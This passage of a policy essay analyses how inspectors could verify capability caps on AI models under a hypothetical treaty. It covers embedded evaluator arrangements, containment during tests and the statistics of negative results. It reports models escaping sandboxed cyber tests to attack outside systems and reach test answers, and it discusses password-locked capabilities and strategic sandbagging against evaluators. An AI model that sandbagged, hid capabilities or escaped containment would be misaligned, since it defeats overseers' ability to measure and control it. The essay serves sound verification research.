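Transluce's pilot with OpenAI is the closest to an audit of a developer's own tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will review selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts from earlier runs. They can also run some of their own tests on a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. However, the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, the ones a cap would most need to cover.

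Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or refute them, which is the same basic structure as a treaty declaration. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's announcement at length, one of the claims Apollo will assess there is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Like the inability claim in the invented example, this claim is much easier to refute than to confirm, because confirming it would require complete records and a reliable way of recognising subversion in them.

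### Who sets the terms

In September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask companies to use several independent evaluators, give them the same access as highly privileged employees, and protect them from retaliation over unflattering findings. They also ask that evaluators control what they publish, subject only to narrow, time-limited redactions, and have no other significant business with the company.

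Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, does not meet the last condition. Anthropic chose the firm and will pay it directly. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published in Tom's Guide, notes that the two companies already run a joint business group.

Anthropic's later arrangement with METR comes much closer to what the letter asks for. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues and has given up the right to block their reports. It can still ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

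OpenAI's terms are narrower, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An engineer who knew about a password lock would be unlikely to report it under those terms. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

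Some of these restrictions would probably remain under a treaty. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest, and a state would surely want to screen a rival's inspectors. During the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the METR and Redwood researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. These are sensible precautions against theft, and they did not stop the researchers from finding flaws.

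But all of this work depends on the developers' consent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If a company offers four days instead of 20, the evaluator can accept, narrow its tests or leave. A treaty would have to give evaluators a right to access and specify what happens when a developer refuses it. Transluce's terms are a useful starting point because Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Under a treaty, an unexplained refusal could trigger a more intrusive inspection.

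The evaluators also mostly assume good faith. They look for faults the company has overlooked, and generally accept that the logs are genuine and that the interface connects to the promised model. This is reasonable when a company has invited outsiders to find its mistakes, and it lets a small team do a great deal in three weeks, but a treaty inspector could not assume good faith. Evaluators' success at finding flaws in monitoring systems is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a developer that had trained its model to fail capability evaluations and removed the relevant files.

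### Containing the model during a test

Models undergoing cyber tests reached real systems more than once in 2026. OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment and then attacked Hugging Face, which held answers to their test, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's models got from supposedly sealed tests to the open internet and then into outside organisations' systems.

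A treaty inspection could be more dangerous than ordinary testing. To find out how capable the model can become, the inspector would switch off the safeguards, build the strongest scaffold it could and perhaps train the model further. If the model then attacked a hospital's network in a third country, each state might blame the other. The treaty should settle beforehand who may stop a run and who is responsible for any damage.

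An escape would also spoil the result, because a model that reaches the internet may find solutions there and score above its own ability. The secure rooms described earlier already cut the computers off from outside networks, mainly to stop people from smuggling out secrets. For capability tests, the isolation also has to withstand a model that looks for a way out, including through the software that runs the test.

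Isolation can also lower a score. Research tasks often involve downloading software and documentation, and a model that could download them in the declared test might fail without them in a sealed room. The test site would need local copies of everything the tasks require, and the developer would have to produce its declared result in the same isolated set-up. Otherwise, a gap between 62 and 70 passes could be partly due to the missing internet connection, and a model whose true score is above the cap could score below it.

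## How much a negative result shows

A failure proves only that the model did not succeed under the conditions of that test, although a single genuine success is enough to prove that it can do the task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites one account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried, but an inspector cannot directly observe whether a model is trying.

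*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some developers, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, have been unable to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models. It concludes that current tests are not good enough to rule out any given harmful capability. These companies had the weights and the staff, and they did not want to deceive themselves, so a treaty inspector is unlikely to do better. The inspector can still work out how much repeated failures to find a capability should lower the estimated chance of a violation.

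### What 60 failures rule out

Suppose the invented treaty also bans any model that can on its own design and train a small model that beats the best existing one of its size. The inspector gives the declared model 60 independent attempts, and all fail.

If the model's chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The inspector looks for the highest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time:

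(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 attempts this gives 4.9%, so the inspector can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 5%. A quicker rule, 3 ÷ n, gives nearly the same answer because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If each attempt lasted eight hours, 3,000 attempts would take 1,000 days of model time, although many copies could run at once.

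The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. A password-locked model could fail 6,000 attempts and still complete the project whenever its developer supplied the password.

### A 1% success rate can be enough

Even if the developer conceals nothing, a success rate below 5% may not be reassuring. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would fail all 60 of the inspector's attempts 55% of the time, but it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success in 100 attempts. A developer with plenty of computing power could therefore get the forbidden result from a model that had probably looked incapable in the inspection. The developer would also need an easy way to recognise the successful attempt, and here it could test the small models that each attempt produced.

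An inspector can try to predict the results of many more attempts than they run. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1 to 100 attempts per problem to predict the success rate with up to 1,000 attempts, and checks the predictions against 10,000 attempts per problem.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem that a model which behaves well in a small test may misbehave once it answers billions of requests. They measured the probability that each request would produce the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, so even a request that had not yet produced it provided information. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a transformed scale, and extended it to larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at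 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

That accuracy would be useful for planning but rough for deciding whether a state has broken a treaty. The method also assumes that the model receives the same kinds of request in the test as in later use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how this assumption can fail when a model has a rare second mode of behaviour. If one request in 10,000 triggers the mode, a test of 100 requests has about a 1% chance of including one, while 100,000 requests in daily use would include about ten. A mode triggered by a password is a more extreme case, because an inspector will almost never enter the password by chance and the developer can use it every time.

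### When failures are strong evidence

A string of failures can be quite informative if a forbidden model would often have succeeded. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, using the ratio of how likely each made that result. Suppose a forbidden model would succeed on 1% of attempts and a permitted one on 0.5%. After n failures, the inspector multiplies the odds that the model is forbidden by

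[(1 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.005)]ⁿ

After 458 failures, the odds fall to about one-tenth of their initial value. If the two success rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 failures would lower the odds by only 23%.

The hypothetical 40% cap is on the favourable side of this comparison. A model with a true pass rate of 55% would pass about 110 of the 200 tasks on average, and would almost never pass as few as 70 by chance. If the model isn't deliberately underperforming and the test conditions are good, the inspector's result is strong evidence against a pass rate that high.

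Kaur also points out that a test is useful only if it separates dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose a search method finds harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One search that finds nothing is then about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean answers on a test where dangerous models misbehave once in 1,000 answers and safe ones half as often. A method that finds harmful behaviour in 90% of both kinds of model gives no evidence. An inspector who wants to catch concealment therefore needs to know how often the inspection exposes a violation and how often it raises a false alarm.

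### Allowing for concealment

Suppose that an analyst puts the chance that a declared model breaches the cap at 10% before the inspection, and that the inspection wrongly raises an alarm for 10% of compliant models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 breach the cap and 900 comply. The inspection clears 810 of the compliant ones. If it exposes 60% of the breaches, it also clears 40 models that it should have caught. The chance that a cleared model breaches the cap is then 40 out of 850, or 4.7%. In general, this is Bayes' rule:

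P(breach after a clean inspection) = b(1 − d) ÷ [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Here b is the chance of a breach before the inspection, d is the exposure rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Both b and f are 10% throughout the table.

| Exposure rate | Chance of a breach after a clean inspection | Chance of a breach after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0% | 18% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 40% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 51% |

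All these inputs are invented. With an exposure rate of 20%, a clean inspection hardly changes the analyst's estimate. The starting estimate also matters, so two governments could accept the same test result and disagree about whether it was reassuring. An analyst from a rival government who starts with a 50% estimate of a breach would still put the chance at 31% after a clean inspection with an exposure rate of 60%.

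No experiment has yet measured the exposure rate for frontier models, and the auditing game was too small for Taylor and colleagues to estimate one. In a larger trial, red teams could build many models with hidden capabilities and mix them with models that have none. The zero-success bound can also be applied to the capabilities inspectors miss. They would have to expose 59 hidden capabilities out of 59 to be 95% confident that the exposure rate is at least 95%. That rate would still apply only to the hiding methods the red teams had used, and a state with more time might find a better one.

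Repeating the inspection would help less than the formula suggests. If two inspections with a 60% exposure rate were independent, a second clean result would cut the chance of a breach from 4.7% to about 2%. But a lock that survived the inspector's methods once would probably survive them again, so the chance would stay close to 4.7%.

### The inability argument

Developers already use negative results to argue that their models are safe. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024) says that AI developers had until then relied mainly on inability arguments, which claim that a system is too weak to cause the harm even if nobody tries to stop it.

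Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the usual steps:

1. A red team lists ways in which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm.
2. It designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that cannot do them cannot carry out those plans either.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after further training on them.
4. Such training reliably brings out the capability if the model has it.
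5. The model will remain incapable while it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as the people and models it is meant to anticipate.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an example in which a developer claims that its model cannot raise a technically skilled amateur to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. They test the claim with hacking exercises and list defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

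To apply the argument to the invented treaty, governments would first have to show that the tasks are a good proxy for the harm they fear, which is that models will speed up the development of stronger models. The tasks mostly measure whether a model can write better training programs. A model might be poor at that and still be good at choosing experiments or finding mistakes in them. It might also fail alone but succeed with occasional hints from an engineer, which is why Goemans and colleagues treat automated tests and tests with human users as separate set-ups. They add that evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly, and that a threshold is hard to interpret without scores from people of known skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a general "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky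 a model will be in practice.

The argument can also be circular. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of an inability claim based on a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability. In the invented treaty, designers might set a ten-minute limit because they believe models make no progress after that. Every model would then stop at ten minutes, so the results would appear to support the limit.

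The next premise is that elicitation was sufficient. Goemans and colleagues recommend improving the prompts, scaffold and training until the model no longer fails for avoidable reasons and further work brings little gain. This is a sensible stopping rule, but meeting it mostly shows that one team has run out of ideas. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a state may have better training examples than the evaluator, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities.

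Clymer and colleagues also rely mainly on training on correct examples to protect against sandbagging. In 2024 they thought frontier models were very unlikely to be able to underperform strategically, but that judgement looks less safe after the experiments in which models did so unprompted. They also considered sandbagging less important for a safety case about misuse, but it is central to a treaty because the developer may have trained the model to do it. Besides the limits of training already described, they point out that the examples may show a different way of doing the task from the one the model uses, or the training process may go wrong.

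Finally, the tested model has to be the one in use. A matching hash shows that the weights are the same, but a model can become more capable without its weights changing if it keeps notes and collects tools over months of work. The risk is greater if the developer keeps training it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that cannot develop a biological weapon until its developer trains it on hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

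If an analyst is 90% sure of each of the three premises and treats them as independent, the chance that all three are true is only 73%. If one were false, the model might still be incapable, but the test would no longer be a good reason to think so. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities to the claims and carry them through the argument.

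### Whether anyone can prove that elicitation was sufficient

The hardest objection to the inability argument is that inspectors may be unable to prove sufficient elicitation for very advanced systems. Scher and Thiergart want such a proof to hold even if the developer or the model is deliberately holding back. A model that is better at research than its inspectors might use methods that none of them would think to elicit.

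*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the evaluator. It assumes that an agent can respond only to differences it perceives. An evaluator that cannot perceive the relevant differences will pass a model, and its pass looks the same as one from an evaluator that can perceive them. Using a more capable AI inspector does not solve this problem, because someone must then establish that this inspector perceives enough.

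In principle, a treaty does not need proof. Governments sign agreements knowing that inspectors will miss some violations, and lowering the chance of a breach from 10% to 0.6% would be valuable. But that reduction depends on a high exposure rate, which nobody has measured.

A cap could also mean that inspectors don't have to test the most difficult models. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as weak for very capable systems. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expect other arguments to replace them in the long run, because models will eventually cross dangerous thresholds. A treaty that worked would stop models from crossing the threshold, so inability arguments could remain usable for longer. But a dishonest developer could submit a very capable model that imitates a weak one, and the inspector would not know that the usual methods were inadequate.

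The objection is therefore convincing against a treaty that requires proof that a model lacks a capability. It is much weaker against the compromise described earlier, which caps the model's score after a stated amount of elicitation, because inspectors can check that they did the agreed work. Governments would have to accept that a more skilled team might have gotten a higher score.

### Leaving a margin below the danger level

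Governments can allow for imperfect elicitation by setting the cap well below the score that worries them. Suppose their advisers think serious danger begins when a model can pass 60% of the tasks with the best available methods. A cap of 40% leaves a margin of 20 points for whatever the inspector missed. The better scaffold imagined earlier, which raised the count from 70 passes to 95, would use up 12.5 of those points. Goemans and colleagues also suggest conservative thresholds, partly because some people keep improvements in elicitation to themselves.

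When a model never completes a task, Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how far it is from succeeding by testing it on easier versions or separate parts of the task. Suppose the banned project has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish the project about once in 1,000 attempts, so 60 attempts will probably all fail. A much weaker model that gets each step right 20% of the time will almost certainly fail all 60 too. Testing the steps separately would distinguish the two models. The difference matters because raising the first model's success rate on each step from 50% to 80% would let it finish the project more than 10% of the time.

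A margin gives little protection against deliberate concealment, since the developer decides how much to hide. A developer whose model can pass 80% of the tasks can make it pass only 20%, then point to the comfortable margin. A low cap also stops honest developers from using models that would have been safe.

### When a clean result should expire

A better scaffold can make an old result misleading even if the weights never change. Clymer and colleagues cite chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, as a past discovery that greatly improved existing models. They say developers can either leave a margin large enough for such discoveries or watch for them. Watching works only if the weights are secure and the developer can withdraw the model.

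A treaty could combine both by giving each result an expiry date that depends on its margin below the cap. The inspector's 35% had an upper bound of 37.6% on the agreed tasks. If new scaffolds raised an unchanged model's score by one point a month, the model might exceed the 40% cap after about ten weeks. A model that scored 20% could go well over a year between inspections. That rate is invented, and inspectors would have to estimate the real one by regularly retesting old open models with new scaffolds.

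Some discoveries will suddenly make models more capable, so certain events should end a result's validity before its expiry date. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching developer communities and public rankings of AI agents for new techniques, and having written procedures for revising the safety case and for taking a model offline quickly. They warn that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. If the developer has published the weights, withdrawal is impossible because anyone may have a copy. An expiry date is then of little use, and the margin has to cover every improvement that people may make later.

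### Evidence from people and from use

Other kinds of evidence can help where repeated tests would all miss the same password-locked capability. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). A hidden capability is useful only if someone uses it, so at least a few staff need access to the password or to a tool that adds it automatically.

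Those staff need a safe way to report, because a state may watch their computers and movements. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspector's side has secured. If every visit lasts the same time, the developer cannot tell who reported anything. An employee who knows of no violation may still notice that a declaration is wrong, so the inspector could ask each visitor to check the parts about their own work. A treaty body might also encourage reports by paying for them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their information leads to. To discourage false reports, the treaty body could pay only after independent evidence confirmed the allegation.

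The way people use a model also gives clues. Scher and Thiergart suggest judging the rough capability of widely deployed systems by looking for economic effects and by interacting with the systems. Inspectors could also compare a model with the developer's other models. If the developer used ten times as much computing power as for its previous model, and the new one is better at everything except AI research, inspectors should ask why, although the auditing game showed that a large model may simply be bad at something.

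Suppose interviews and whistleblowing would reveal 30% of breaches and produce false reports about 2% of compliant models. If nobody reports anything, the chance of a breach falls from 4.7% to 3.4%. Suppose monitoring of the model's use would reveal half of all breaches, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If it finds nothing either, the chance falls to 1.8%. These rates are also invented, and the calculation assumes that the methods fail independently. They might not if a state limited the secret to 20 loyal people, who might reveal nothing in interviews or to the whistleblower programme and might leave few signs of use.

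### The cost of false alarms

With the 60% exposure rate in the table, 100 inspections would produce about 15 alarms, and nine of them would be about compliant models. After a false alarm between rival states, the accused government may have to reveal secrets or stop using a valuable model to clear its name, and it may suspect the inspection was a pretext for learning about its technology. The accusing government may find it hard to back down in public, as the long dispute over Soviet nuclear tests suggests. If most alarms turn out to be false, both sides may also start to ignore them.

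Inspectors could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose a stricter rule lowers the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% and the exposure rate from 60% to 40%. An alarm would then mean an 82% chance of a breach instead of 40%. A clean inspection would be slightly less reassuring, with a 6.3% chance of a breach instead of 4.7%. The stricter rule is probably better if an alarm leads directly to a public accusation, while the more sensitive rule makes sense if the first alarm leads only to a private follow-up check.

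### What an ambiguous result should trigger

Studies of arms control have recommended a permanent commission of experts from both sides. Such a commission could handle the request for clarification that Baker and colleagues would begin with. In the invented example, 85 passes is consistent with either compliance or violation. If the inspector counts 85, the commission could compare the two sides' results task by task and look for faulty tasks or differences in software. This might settle many disputes without either government making an accusation.

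If the explanation is unconvincing, inspectors would investigate that model or team more closely. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear facility measure its whole inventory again, which is slow and expensive. For an AI model, inspectors could repeat the suite many times, train several copies of the weights and interview the engineers who did the last stage of training. Suppose inspectors doing this would detect 90% of breaches and wrongly accuse 5% of compliant developers. If the first alarm left a 40% chance of a breach, a second alarm would raise it to 92%, and a clean result would lower it to about 7%. The second stage would have to use different methods from the first, or it might repeat the same mistake. The expense of an investigation also gives developers a reason to keep good records and stay well below the cap.

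Inspectors could then ask for more than a score, such as transcripts of the failed tasks. Baker and colleagues would widen access gradually to protect secrets for as long as possible. The developer's own staff, who already know much of the material, would get access first, and the inspector would read the code only as a last resort.

In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on the declared machines, but not work in a hidden data centre. Because a shutdown could be very costly, a treaty might set a time limit and provide compensation for a developer that turned out to be innocent.

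Some results will remain ambiguous, and a developer could exploit this by keeping every model just inside the ambiguous range. Baker and colleagues suggest deterring this with a partial penalty, or a full penalty applied with some probability. In the invented treaty, a developer with three unresolved results in a row might face a cap of 35% on its next model.
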